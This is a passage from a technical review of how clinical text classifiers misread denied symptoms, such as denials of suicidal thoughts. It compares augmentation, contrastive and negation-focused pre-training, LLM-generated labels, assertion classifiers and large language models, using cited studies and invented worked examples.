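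The PHQ-9 version would magnify any errors in reading denials, because it labels a post as depressed if the answer to any one of the nine items is yes. If a person denies all nine symptoms and the program independently misreads each denial with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A real PHQ-9 adds up the item scores, so one wrong answer matters much less. The suicide scale's more severe labels require several yes answers together, so a single misread denial is less likely to produce the most serious label.

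*ClinicalBench* reports a last case in which added knowledge may have hurt performance. A version of the system that also gave the language model medical guidelines and 201 clinical calculators scored below the version that chose facts by question type. The author suspects that the extra material crowded out what the questions needed, but the version with guidelines also lacked retrieval by question type, which could explain the lower score by itself. In a smaller test on six patients, adding guidelines and calculators to an otherwise similar system changed scores by −1.2 to +2.7 points, depending on the length of the patients' records.

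## Do added or altered training examples reduce the error?

Hand-written rules correct a classifier's output without changing the classifier. A research team can instead change the text the model learns from. There are four main ways to do this:

- Augmentation adds altered copies of existing training texts. For negation, the useful copies are those whose label changes, such as "I do not want to die" beside "I want to die".
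- Contrastive training moves the vectors of texts with similar meanings closer together and those of texts with opposite meanings further apart.
- Further pre-training gives the encoder more text with negation in it before anyone fine-tunes it on symptoms.
- A large language model can write new training sentences, or label real ones, for a smaller model to learn from.

Augmentation doesn't always involve negation. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) used a large language model to paraphrase posts for its suicide-risk classifier, with instructions to keep the meaning and risk level the same. The paraphrases add variety, but none turns a disclosure into a denial, so they don't further train the classifier to take the word "not" into account.

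### Adding negated copies

The invented training set from earlier had 1,000 sentences, of which 95 affirmed suicidal thoughts and 5 denied them. If the team adds a negated copy of each affirmation, labelled "no", the set will have 95 affirmations and 100 denials, and the precision of the keyword rule will fall from 95% to 95/195, or 49%.

The training loss also changes. A model that predicts only from the label's frequency now has an average loss of 0.295, and one that also uses the keyword has a loss of 0.123. The keyword therefore removes 58% of the loss instead of 94%. To remove the other 42%, a model has to use the negations or memorise the sentences.

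Labelling the altered copies is the difficult part. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a simple program that makes copies for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The program inserts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so "A dog is playing in the park" becomes "A dog is not playing in the park", and it changes the label from "follows" to "contradicts".

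A similar program for symptoms would insert a negation into each sentence, or delete the negation if the sentence already has one. It could then label every edited copy "no" or reverse the original label. The table applies both labeling rules to four invented sentences.

| Original | Original label | Edited copy | Correct label | Always "no" | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want to die | Suicidal thoughts: yes | I do not want to die | No | No | No |
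| I can't sleep | Sleep problems: yes | I can sleep | No | No | No |
| I want to live | Suicidal thoughts: no | I do not want to live | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| I want to see my sister | Suicidal thoughts: no | I do not want to see my sister | No | No | Yes (wrong) |

Adding a negated copy of a training sentence can remove a symptom, as with "I can't sleep", or introduce one, as with "I want to live". Labelling every negated copy "no" (symptom absent) would therefore train the classifier to clear someone who says she does not want to live. Even if only nearly all the copies are labelled "no", the classifier may learn that "not" itself means "healthy". Reversing each sentence's original label avoids that mistake, but it wrongly labels sentences such as "I don't want to see my sister" as suicidal.

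Someone has to check the altered copies of training examples one symptom at a time, because a negated statement can still describe a symptom. For example, not wanting to see a sister might be a sign of lost interest. The training data also need negations both in examples where the symptom is present and in examples where it is absent.

*Shrome at Touché* (2026) shows how augmentation can upset this balance. The system classifies sentences by whether they assert a causal link, deny one or do neither. Denials contained a negation cue about four times as often as assertions. Denials were also the rarest class, so the developers used a language model to write more, which raised their number from 886 to 3,319 and made them the largest class. This made "not" a stronger sign of a denial, unless the new examples contained far fewer negation cues than the old ones.

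Editing a recorded fact produces more reliable labels than editing a sentence's grammar. *NAST* (2026) starts from annotations of chest X-ray reports that list a condition, whether it is present, its location and its severity. It changes exactly one of these at a time and generates text from the result, which gives about a million image-text pairs. Changing "present" to "absent" in the annotation also sets the correct label, so no one has to interpret a sentence to determine it. The pairs leave out uncertain findings, however, so they don't teach a model to separate "absent" from "possible".

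Tests outside medicine suggest that the quality of the altered texts matters. In *Macro* (2026), only one of three methods of generating them improved accuracy on both test datasets, and another lowered accuracy on both, by 0.8% and 2.2%. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that the best set of added examples raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited pairs, which were made in much the same way as the added examples, but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on the standard test. A hospital would need to know which of these two tests its own notes more closely resemble.

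### Contrastive training on negated sentences

General-purpose encoders often give a sentence and its negation similar vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MPNet, an encoder related to BERT. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" was 0.81, compared with 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real", so the contradiction was slightly closer to the original sentence than the restatement was.

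To correct this, the researchers built training examples from sets of three sentences:

1. They took 50,000 mostly affirmative sentences from public datasets, including image captions and Simple English Wikipedia.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions of each. One negated the verb, one used a word such as "no" or "never", one used a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", and one replaced a word with its opposite, so that a flying plane became a grounded one.
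3. GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions, with phrases such as "reportedly" or "it's not entirely clear".
4. A filter removed versions that differed too much from the original, which left about 31,000 sentences.
5. Combining each original with one of its two hedged versions and one of its four negated versions gave 248,000 triples.

The training loss for an original sentence *a*, a hedged version *h* and negated versions *n* is

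−log [ exp *s*(*a*, *h*) / (exp *s*(*a*, *h*) + Σ exp *s*(*a*, *n*)) ],

where *s* is the cosine similarity. The loss falls when the hedged version moves closer to the original or a negated one moves away. After training, the similarity to the "hoax" sentence was 0.39 and the similarity to the "no doubt" sentence was 0.85. The encoder had not simply learned to push away every sentence containing "no".

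The table shows the effect on four negation benchmarks and on general ability. The scales differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Test | MPNet | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: ranking documents for contrasting queries (guessing: 25) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: searches that exclude something (guessing: 50) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot: similarity of sentence pairs, many with negation | 34.9 | 55.7 |
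| M3-Counterfactual: altered statements from medical research | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General ability, 56 datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Retrieval datasets only | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Classification datasets only | 65.1 | 69.7 |

General ability fell slightly overall, but retrieval got much worse while classification improved, most of all on sentiment datasets. This is mildly encouraging for symptom screening, since a symptom classifier is more like a sentiment classifier than a search engine.

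The hedged sentences seem to have helped preserve general ability. Removing them raised the average on the negation benchmarks slightly, from 54.2 to 55.6, but lowered the average on a 16-dataset subset of the general tests from 57.3 to 56.3. The original MPNet averaged 60.7 on that subset.

Truong and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a generative model, on pairs from the same data. Its average score on the negation benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 67.1. Most of the mathematical errors they examined were miscalculations in otherwise correct equations. A hospital that uses a model only to label symptoms could accept that loss more easily than one that also uses it to calculate doses.

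*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* describes a medical version of contrastive training in which each example combined an X-ray and its description with an X-ray and description of the opposite condition. The model repeatedly compared "effusion" with "no effusion". If "no" is the only negation cue in such pairs, they give the model little help with "denied" or "was ruled out".

### Further pre-training on negation

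An older approach changes the encoder before fine-tuning. During ordinary pre-training, BERT and RoBERTa learn to guess words hidden at random, so they seldom have to guess a negation cue. For *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training* (2022), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues collected 1.38 million sentences with negation, half from Wikipedia and half from descriptions of clinical trials, which use many negatives to specify who can't take part.

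They then continued RoBERTa's pre-training and always hid the negation cue, using a different marker from the one for other hidden words. For example, the model had to restore both "No" and "hypertension" in "No serious complications such as hypertension, diabetes". Finally, they fine-tuned the model to find negation cues and their scope.

The average F1 for cues rose by 1.3 points, from 90.6, when the training and test texts came from the same collection, and by 3.3 points, from 69.6, when they came from different collections. The gains for scope were 1.6 and 1.7 points, respectively.

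The most relevant collection is a set of vets' informal notes, which use abbreviations such as NAD. A model fine-tuned on biology abstracts had an F1 of 70.6 for detecting cues in these notes, and extra pre-training raised this to 72.5. A model fine-tuned on vets' notes scored 87.8 without any extra pre-training. Fine-tuning on labelled vets' notes instead of abstracts therefore raised F1 by about 17 points, compared with about 2 for the extra pre-training.

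Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, designed a task that a model can't solve by treating "not" as a sign of one answer. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia and reversed the meaning of the second sentence to make a false continuation. In their example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images", and the false version is "It displayed some images." Their program adds a negation to half of the sentences and removes one from the other half, so "not" is equally common in true and false continuations.

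A second task was to predict from the first sentence alone whether the next sentence would contain a negation. The researchers trained models on each task separately and on both together.

The program reversed the meaning correctly in 96 of the 100 sentences the researchers checked. They had first tried Llama 2 and GPT-4, but these models also changed other parts of the sentences in ways that preserved the original meaning. Anyone who asks a large model to write minimal pairs faces the same risk.

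The main test was CondaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain negation. Each passage appears in its original form, as a paraphrase, with the scope of the negation changed, and with the negation removed. The strictest score counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions. The table shows this score for the best of the three training options.

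| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| BERT-large | 3.6% | 11.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4% | 17.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 29.6% | 34.8% |

The best model still got at least one version wrong for about two-thirds of the questions. On QNLI, a dataset in which most negations are unimportant, RoBERTa-large's macro-F1 on the important ones rose from 0.78 to 0.95. But there are only about 20 of these, so the gain amounts to a few answers.

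Training on both tasks together also lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on one test of factual knowledge from 15.5% to 3.7%, although training on the continuation task alone left it unchanged.

Neither the two pre-training studies nor the contrastive study tested a symptom classifier. An encoder trained with these methods might need fewer labelled denials to learn to tell denied symptoms from reported ones, but it could still learn to rely on symptom keywords during fine-tuning. These methods are therefore more likely to supplement correctly labelled denials than to replace them.

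### Labels from a large model

Having clinicians label denials correctly is expensive. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models could do it instead. They reused the 6,000 Taiwanese radiology reports from the earlier comparison of NegEx and ALBERT, with 4,200 for training, 600 for validation and 1,200 for testing.

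A radiologist labelled every report. A second physician independently labelled 1,000 of them and agreed closely with the radiologist (a kappa of 0.957, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also gave three large language models ten labelled examples each and had them label the training reports. They then fine-tuned three encoders on each set of labels and measured how well the encoders detected negation around 12 alert words, such as "fracture" and "tumor".

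The table gives the F1 scores with all 4,200 training reports. The last column is for the large model labelling the test reports itself.

| Source of labels | BERT | ALBERT | Bio_ClinicalBERT | Large model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.984 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.924 | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.950 |

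Every encoder did better when trained on human labels than on labels from the large models. The average gap was 0.042 with 42 to 840 training reports and 0.022 with 1,260 or more. GPT-5.3 Chat was the best of the three large models at the task, but encoders trained on its labels were not reliably better than encoders trained on labels from the other two.

A serious weakness with templates does not show in the overall scores. The test set had 169 alert words negated by a sign or a form such as "Dense MCA sign: No". BERT missed about 5 of them after training on the radiologist's labels and about 57 after training on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels, although GPT-5.3 Chat itself missed only about 5. ALBERT's recall fell much less, from 0.951 to 0.937. "Suicidal behavior: denied" has the same form, so a hospital using this method for suicide screening should test its templates separately.

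The researchers estimated that labelling the training reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours. Using GPT-5.3 Chat instead cost about $76 and took 6 to 12 hours of work on the prompt. Processing the 1,200 test reports then cost about one cent with ALBERT and $21.80 with GPT-5.3 Chat. People still have to label the examples in the prompt and a test set to check the result.

The study's subtitle calls it "multisite", but the reports came from three branches of one institution, and the researchers pooled them before splitting them into training and test sets, so the study did not test transfer between sites. About 23% of the patients in the test set also had reports in the training or validation data, though removing these patients changed the scores very little. The encoders were trained specifically to detect negation, so the results show that a large model can supply labels for a negation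 filter, but not that its labels would fix a symptom classifier.

### Synthetic symptoms, but few denials

Large models can also write the training text, which avoids using private patient records. In *SynSym*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to generate 18,254 short texts expressing 14 symptoms of depression. GPT-4o first divided each symptom into narrower concepts, then wrote first-person statements in clinical and everyday language. Two psychiatrists rated a sample of 300 statements and gave nearly perfect scores for how well the statements matched their labels.

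The table shows macro-F1 for MentalBERT, an encoder pre-trained on mental-health posts, on three sets of real social media posts.

| Training data | PsySym | PRIMATE | D2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.811 | 0.643 | 0.603 |
| Synthetic texts | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.518 |
| Synthetic texts, then real posts | 0.830 | 0.650 | 0.614 |

Adding synthetic texts to real posts helped slightly, but replacing the real posts with them gave worse results. The 0.518 also overstates how well the model trained only on synthetic texts performed, because the researchers tested it on D2S posts that a language model had rewritten in plainer language.

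SynSym has no category for denials. It uses prompts to generate statements that express a symptom, and a final check removes any that don't express it clearly. A sentence such as "I have no suicidal thoughts" should fail that check. The data does include negation that expresses a symptom, such as "I'm not feeling anything at all" for depressed mood. A classifier trained on these texts could therefore treat both "suicidal" and "not" as signs of illness. Kang and colleagues don't report how their models handled denials, so it is unknown whether this happens.

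In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) created synthetic psychiatric notes in Spanish by asking Llama 3 70B to write sentences around symptom phrases that clinicians had marked in real notes. They did not ask for negated, past or uncertain versions. Mistral-small, a smaller model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 on real notes when trained on the synthetic notes and 0.86 when trained on real ones.

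Unlike the radiology study, this one tested the models at a second hospital, where macro-F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16. But the task was to find mentions of a symptom, whether or not the note said the patient had it. A model could therefore be marked correct for detecting suicidal ideation in a note that denies it.

### From added text to real notes

Templates are the easiest way to add denials. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* describes using common phrases for negated, suspected and past conditions to fill gaps in the training data for MiADE, which extracts medical information at the point of care. A model may learn the phrases in the templates without learning to recognize denials in general. For example, a training set built only from "denies X" and "no evidence of X" contains no example of "X: none".

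Models can generalise to some extent beyond the negation cues targeted in training. Rezaei and Blanco edited only sentences with "not", "n't" and "never", yet accuracy improved on CondaQA, which has more than 200 negation cues. However, the CondaQA passages and the extra pre-training text all came from Wikipedia.

*Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*, a clinical study by Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (October 2026), shows how badly training on synthetic data can transfer. The researchers wanted to identify veterans on parole or probation from their medical notes. They used GPT-4o-mini to write training examples and GPT-4.1 to check them. Of the 7,579 examples they kept, 25.1% were negated, so this dataset included the denials that SynSym lacks.

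Two RoBERTa encoders reached a macro-F1 of 95% to 96% on held-out synthetic examples but only about 30% on 293 real notes. On those notes, a keyword search for "parole" and "probation" scored 76.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same synthetic examples as the encoders, scored 81.4%.

The synthetic examples were single sentences averaging 15 words, while the real notes averaged 729. The researchers split each note into overlapping passages of three sentences and combined the results, so an encoder had many chances per note to make a mistake on unfamiliar text.

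The researchers excluded negated mentions from the real test set, so negation can't explain the encoders' failure, and Llama's better score isn't evidence that it can recognize denials in real notes. Adding a negation rule to the keyword search raised its score by 10 points on the synthetic examples but by only 1 point on the real notes. A team that relied on the synthetic test would have greatly overestimated the rule's benefit on the real notes.

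None of these studies shows that adding or altering training examples makes models misread fewer denials of suicidal thoughts in the records of patients not included in training. Researchers could test this on the labelled London sentences by training on some patients' records and testing on others.

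## Does a different model or task design reduce the error?

The best scores for negation come from models trained on a narrower task than symptom classification. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Pulmonary Nodules and Nodule Characteristics from Radiology Reports*, fine-tuned eight encoders to detect whether each lung nodule mentioned in a report was negated. Seven, including ordinary BERT, made no errors on the test set. The eighth, RoBERTa-base, marked one real nodule as negated.

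The test set had only 24 negated mentions, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true miss rate of up to about 12%. The 2010 i2b2 hospital notes are a larger test, with 2,594 absent findings. In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) report a score of 0.972 on these for a classifier built on BioBERT, a version of BERT with extra pre-training on biomedical text. They work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software, and their table doesn't name the measure. But the figure is credible because van Aken and colleagues had earlier reported an F1 of 0.972 for absent findings.

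### What marking the finding changes

These assertion classifiers use the same kind of encoder as symptom classifiers. Their advantage comes from the task and the labels.

In a symptom classifier's training data, the word "suicidal" separates most positive texts from most negative ones. This keyword removed 94% of the loss in the invented suicide data. Every example in an assertion classifier's training data mentions the finding, so the mention doesn't help predict the label. The nodule study's training set, for example, had 116 negated mentions and 288 others. A model that had learned only how common the two labels are would have an average loss of 0.60, and recognising the word "nodule" would not reduce it.

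With the marker, the correct answer also depends on which finding the negation applies to. "Patient reports low mood, denies suicidal ideation" would appear twice in the training data, once with each finding marked, and the correct answers would differ. A model that ignores the marker would give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

Marking mentions doesn't help much without enough training examples in which the finding is absent. If 95 of 100 marked suicide mentions are affirmed, a model can answer "present" every time and be right 95% of the time. The classifier in *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* had no separate label for denied findings, and it missed plain negations despite the marking. By contrast, 29% of the nodule mentions used for training were explicitly labelled as negated.

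Annotators may not need to mark the cue or its scope as well. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* found that its transformers did not need separate training phases for cue and scope, although the researchers say this needs further testing.

A model can also get a perfect score by using a clue other than negation. Radiologists often record a nodule's size and position, which they can do only if it exists, so a model could do well by treating a measurement as a sign that the nodule is present. Yang and colleagues attribute the scores to very consistent negation patterns in radiology reports. Both explanations could be right, and only minimal pairs would distinguish them.

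A system also has to find a mention before it can check whether it is negated. Yang and colleagues' complete system, which found nodules and their characteristics, linked them and checked for negation, had an F1 of 0.887. In a suicide screen, a keyword search for the usual terms would miss "I do not want to be alive", so the sentence would never reach the assertion classifier.

### New hospitals and new kinds of note

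Van Aken and colleagues' best encoder lost 8 points of F1 on physician letters and almost 13 on scientific publications. Ji reports a far larger drop from the i2b2 notes to University of Pittsburgh Medical Center notes about snoring and sleep apnoea. The table shows F1 for negated findings.

| System | i2b2 notes | Sleep notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, simple prompt | 0.86 | 0.14 |
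| Llama 2 7B, step-by-step prompt | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, best prompt on the sleep notes | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| ConText rules | 0.74 | 0.30 |

A fall from 0.98 to 0.14 would make the model useless at the second hospital, but there are three reasons to doubt the size of the fall. Only 15 of the 92 sleep test items were negated. The fine-tuned Llama's sleep scores are identical to those of the simply prompted version in four of six categories, which could be a copying error. It is also unclear from the description of the experiments whether Ji retrained the models on the sleep notes.

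ConText's score also fell by more than half, although its rules don't depend on training data. The sleep notes must therefore be harder or labelled differently, so a trained model's failure to adapt can't be the whole explanation.

*Negation's Not Solved*, a 2014 comparison of several clinical text collections, concluded that negation detection is easy to optimise for one collection but hard to generalise. Performance depended most on whether the training data included text from the target collection. Adding more data from elsewhere did not reliably help, and neither did techniques for adapting a model to new text. The systems it tested predate transformers, but *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* cites later evidence that neural models have the same problem, even within one medical domain.

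A hospital that wants an assertion classifier should therefore label some of its own notes. The labeled set can be small when the wording is regular, since the nodule models learned from only 404 mentions.

### Proposing a symptom, then checking it

An assertion classifier needs a finding to check. In a two-stage system, another model can supply one by selecting a candidate symptom for each sentence, which the classifier then labels present or absent. For "I'm already happy with who I am and what I do", the first model might select worthlessness because the sentence is about self-worth, and the classifier should then label it absent.

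In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested this design on the Reddit sentences in ReDSM5. The first stage was an encoder, and the second was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, a generative model. They fine-tuned DeepSeek on 904 sentences marked present and 259 marked absent. The prompt included a short definition of the symptom, and the model had to check its first judgement against that definition before giving a final answer.

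When the second stage received the correct symptom for every sentence, it identified 224 of 244 present symptoms as present but only 29 of 80 absent ones as absent. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 75% for always answering "present".

For suicidal thoughts, the F1 was 0.971 for the second stage and 0.939 for the whole system. The test set had only one sentence about suicide labelled "absent", so these scores are almost no evidence of how well the system recognizes denial. The precision and recall imply that the second stage wrongly labelled that sentence "present" and rejected one of the 34 real cases, so it did slightly worse than always answering "present".

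Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model to do the whole task in one step, by choosing from nine symptoms and "no symptom". Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of splitting the task. The last column of the table comes from a single run.

| System | Macro-F1 | Absent sentences recognised | F1 for suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa, one step | 0.633 | 24 of 80 | 0.941 |
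| DeepSeek, one step | 0.661 | 29 of 80 | 0.892 |
| Encoder, then DeepSeek | 0.690 | 29 of 80 | 0.939 |

The third column comes from the same run. Splitting the task into two stages did not help DeepSeek recognise more of the sentences labelled absent, and the gain in macro-F1 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.50). On suicidal thoughts, the much smaller MentalRoBERTa did as well as the two-stage system.

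The prompt's wording may have contributed to the second stage's errors. The published version allows brief, mild or implicit expressions of a symptom to count as present. It contains no instruction about negation, although the paper's methods section describes one. Fine-tuning didn't improve results on sentences labelled absent. DeepSeek's F1 for these was 0.472 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, and 0.453 in the final design.

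A second stage like this one can only accept or reject a flag, so it reduces false alarms at the risk of adding missed cases. If the original system in the earlier invented example, with 950 correct flags and 1,800 false alarms, passed all its flags to a verifier with the error rates above, the verifier would remove about 650 false alarms and 78 correct flags. That is roughly eight false alarms removed for each extra missed case, compared with 32 for the fix in that example. A verifier trained on clinical notes might do much better, since clinicians record the absence of symptoms in more regular language than Reddit users do.

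The first stage can also propose the wrong symptom. A psychiatrist who reviewed some of the system's explanations found that the first stage had proposed an unrelated symptom for a sentence describing a suicide attempt. The second stage could accept or reject that symptom but could not replace it. A suicide screen could avoid this problem by always including suicide among the symptoms the second stage checks, whatever the first stage proposes.

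### Present, absent or unclear

A prompted large language model can find a symptom and judge its status in one step. Developers can also allow a third answer, "unclear", for texts that don't make the status clear.

A yes-or-no prompt has trouble with notes that don't mention the symptom at all. While developing their prompt, Saha and Edgcomb saw early errors on notes that denied suicidal thoughts, so they added a rule that the model should answer "no" only if the patient denies such thoughts and the note describes no self-injury. In repeated runs on 100 synthetic development notes, the model caught all 50 positive cases and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 negative ones. But taken literally, the rule allows no correct answer for a note that never mentions suicide.

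*Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) tested a three-way format on 706 posts from each of two Reddit collections. Three language models marked each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and had to support every "present" with a word-for-word quotation. For the two largest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at least 97.7% of the quotations appeared in the post.

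An accurate quotation shows that the words are in the text, but the model may still have misinterpreted them. For example, a model could quote "suicidal ideation" from "denies suicidal ideation" and answer "present". Asking the model to quote the whole sentence would let a reviewer see the mistake and let a rule system check the quotation for a negation cue.

Chen's models used "absent" in only 0.06% to 0.54% of their judgements, and almost all their other judgements were "present" or "unclear". When the prompt also asked for quotations to support "absent", DeepSeek's use of the label rose only from 0.30% to 0.35%. Chen concludes that the label was rare because of the posts, not the wording of the prompt. The study therefore shows that models can avoid treating an unmentioned symptom as denied, but it hardly tests whether they recognise a denial.

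Chen's system then used a rule to convert the number of symptoms marked present into a severity label, so "unclear" and "absent" both counted as zero. Someone in serious trouble who mentioned only two symptoms could get a low score. With the rule's thresholds fitted to labelled posts, Claude and DeepSeek each missed 49 of the 56 severe posts in one collection. In the other, Claude missed 36 of 50 and DeepSeek missed 49. When the models reasoned in free text and chose the severity label themselves, they missed 41 or 42 of the 56 severe posts in the first collection, and 19 and 16 of the 50 in the second.

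Models also don't use "unclear" as a clinician would. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) tested prompted models on questions about what discharge summaries documented. The clinician marked only 38 of 2,300 answers "unclear". The models often answered those 38 questions with a firm yes or no, and sometimes answered "unclear" where the clinician had been definite. Because the label is rare, a model that never used it could still agree with the clinician on 98.3% of answers. An evaluation of a suicide screen should therefore score the unclear cases separately.

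### Large models compared with encoders

Most comparisons between encoders and large language models change both the model and its training. In their company study, Kocaman and colleagues fine-tuned both BioBERT and Llama 3.1 8B on the i2b2 notes, which better isolates the effect of the model.

| System | Trained on i2b2? | Score for absent findings | Seconds per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.975 | 294 |
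| BioBERT | Yes | 0.972 | 4 |
| NegEx | No (rules) | 0.897 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | No (prompted) | 0.891 | – |
| Amazon's medical text service | No | 0.788 | – |
| Microsoft's medical text service | No | 0.761 | – |

The times are for a graphics processor, but BioBERT needed only 5 seconds on an ordinary processor. With the same task and training data, a model about 70 times larger scored 0.003 higher. Training mattered much more than size, since GPT-4o scored 0.08 below BioBERT.

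The comparison with other companies' products is less trustworthy. The terms of the i2b2 data forbid sending it to outside services, so Kocaman and colleagues replaced personal details and medical terms before giving the notes to GPT-4o, which may have made the notes harder to interpret. They scored the Amazon and Microsoft services only on findings those services had detected. GPT-4o is also an old model. In this year's study of Taiwanese radiology reports, GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 of 0.974 after seeing ten examples, close to the 0.985 of a BERT model trained on a radiologist's labels.

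Encoders are still the better choice for large jobs because they are faster. At the speeds in the table, a million findings would take BioBERT 11 hours and Llama 34 days. Large language models can run faster than the company's figure for Llama, though. The DeepSeek model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned took about 0.5 seconds per sentence when it gave only an answer. Adding a definition, a self-check and a short explanation raised this to 3.1 seconds. Their encoders took about 0.005 seconds.

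In November 2026, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues published a much larger benchmark in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*. They asked 46 language models whether each of 380 notes from two American hospitals showed that the patient had each of 29 conditions, including depression and drug abuse. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
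| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 15.1% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% | 34.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.4% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 66.7% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% |

The best F1 of 72.5% isn't comparable with the 0.97 for assertion classifiers, because the models in this test had to search a whole note, often more than a thousand words long, and sometimes infer a condition from a drug or a test result. The smallest Qwen model evidently answered "yes" to almost every question, since its result of 15.1% matches the share of questions for which "yes" was correct.

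Among the open models, the larger ones mainly had better precision. A misread denial is a false alarm, so better handling of negation would raise precision, but so would almost any other improvement. Mukherjee and colleagues don't separate conditions that are denied in a note from those that aren't mentioned, so their results don't show whether negation handling improved. Recall could also fall as precision rose. Between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, the share of missed conditions roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%.

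Drug abuse is the most suggestive case, because clinicians often record that a patient denies using drugs. The estimated average F1 was 12% for the Llama family and 18% for Qwen, compared with 76% for GPT and 77% for Claude. The open models could have scored lower because they misread these denials as drug abuse. But only nine of the 380 notes recorded drug abuse, so even a modest rate of false positives, whatever their cause, would make precision very low.

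The benchmark included no encoders, and its newest commercial model dates from October 2024, so its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Consistency depends on the format as well as the model. Chen ran the same prompts twice on 706 posts. With free-text reasoning, 105 severity labels changed between runs for one of the two largest models and 132 for the other. With the structured format, only 21 and 29 changed. A fine-tuned encoder normally gives the same output for the same text, but retraining it can produce a different classifier, as Li and colleagues' three DeBERTa runs showed.

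### Larger and newer encoders

The best available evidence, from Li and colleagues, is discouraging for a hospital that wants to keep its symptom labels and fine-tune a better encoder. DeBERTa is newer than BERT and RoBERTa, but its macro-F1 in the one-step task averaged only 0.258, compared with 0.633 for MentalRoBERTa.

In the run reported in detail, DeBERTa recognised 48 of the 80 absent sentences, twice as many as MentalRoBERTa. But its precision implies that it answered "no symptom" for about 124 sentences and was wrong about some 76 of them. It also identified no cases of five of the nine symptoms. The training set of 1,163 sentences may have been too small for DeBERTa, and MentalRoBERTa had extra pre-training on mental-health posts. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a newer architecture.

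The nodule study doesn't show whether a different model reduces the error, because its negation test was too easy. GatorTron, an encoder with 345 million parameters trained on more than 90 billion words, had a perfect score, but so did BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. They were also nearly equal at finding the nodules and their characteristics, with F1 scores of 0.927 and 0.926.

Larger encoders sometimes do better on harder tests. On CondaQA, the set of questions about negated passages, RoBERTa-large did far better than RoBERTa-base even without the extra pre-training on negation, but BERT-large did hardly any better than BERT-base. All four models had been trained on questions that required them to use negation, but training a larger encoder on symptom labels that a keyword can predict would do little to teach it to use negation.

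Another option is to keep the encoder but change how much each of its layers learns. NAST, the method for medical image-text models that also produced the edited X-ray annotations, estimates how much each layer contributes to processing negation. During fine-tuning, it makes larger changes to the layers that contribute more. Researchers could try this on a symptom classifier, but they would still need training examples in which a denial changes the label.
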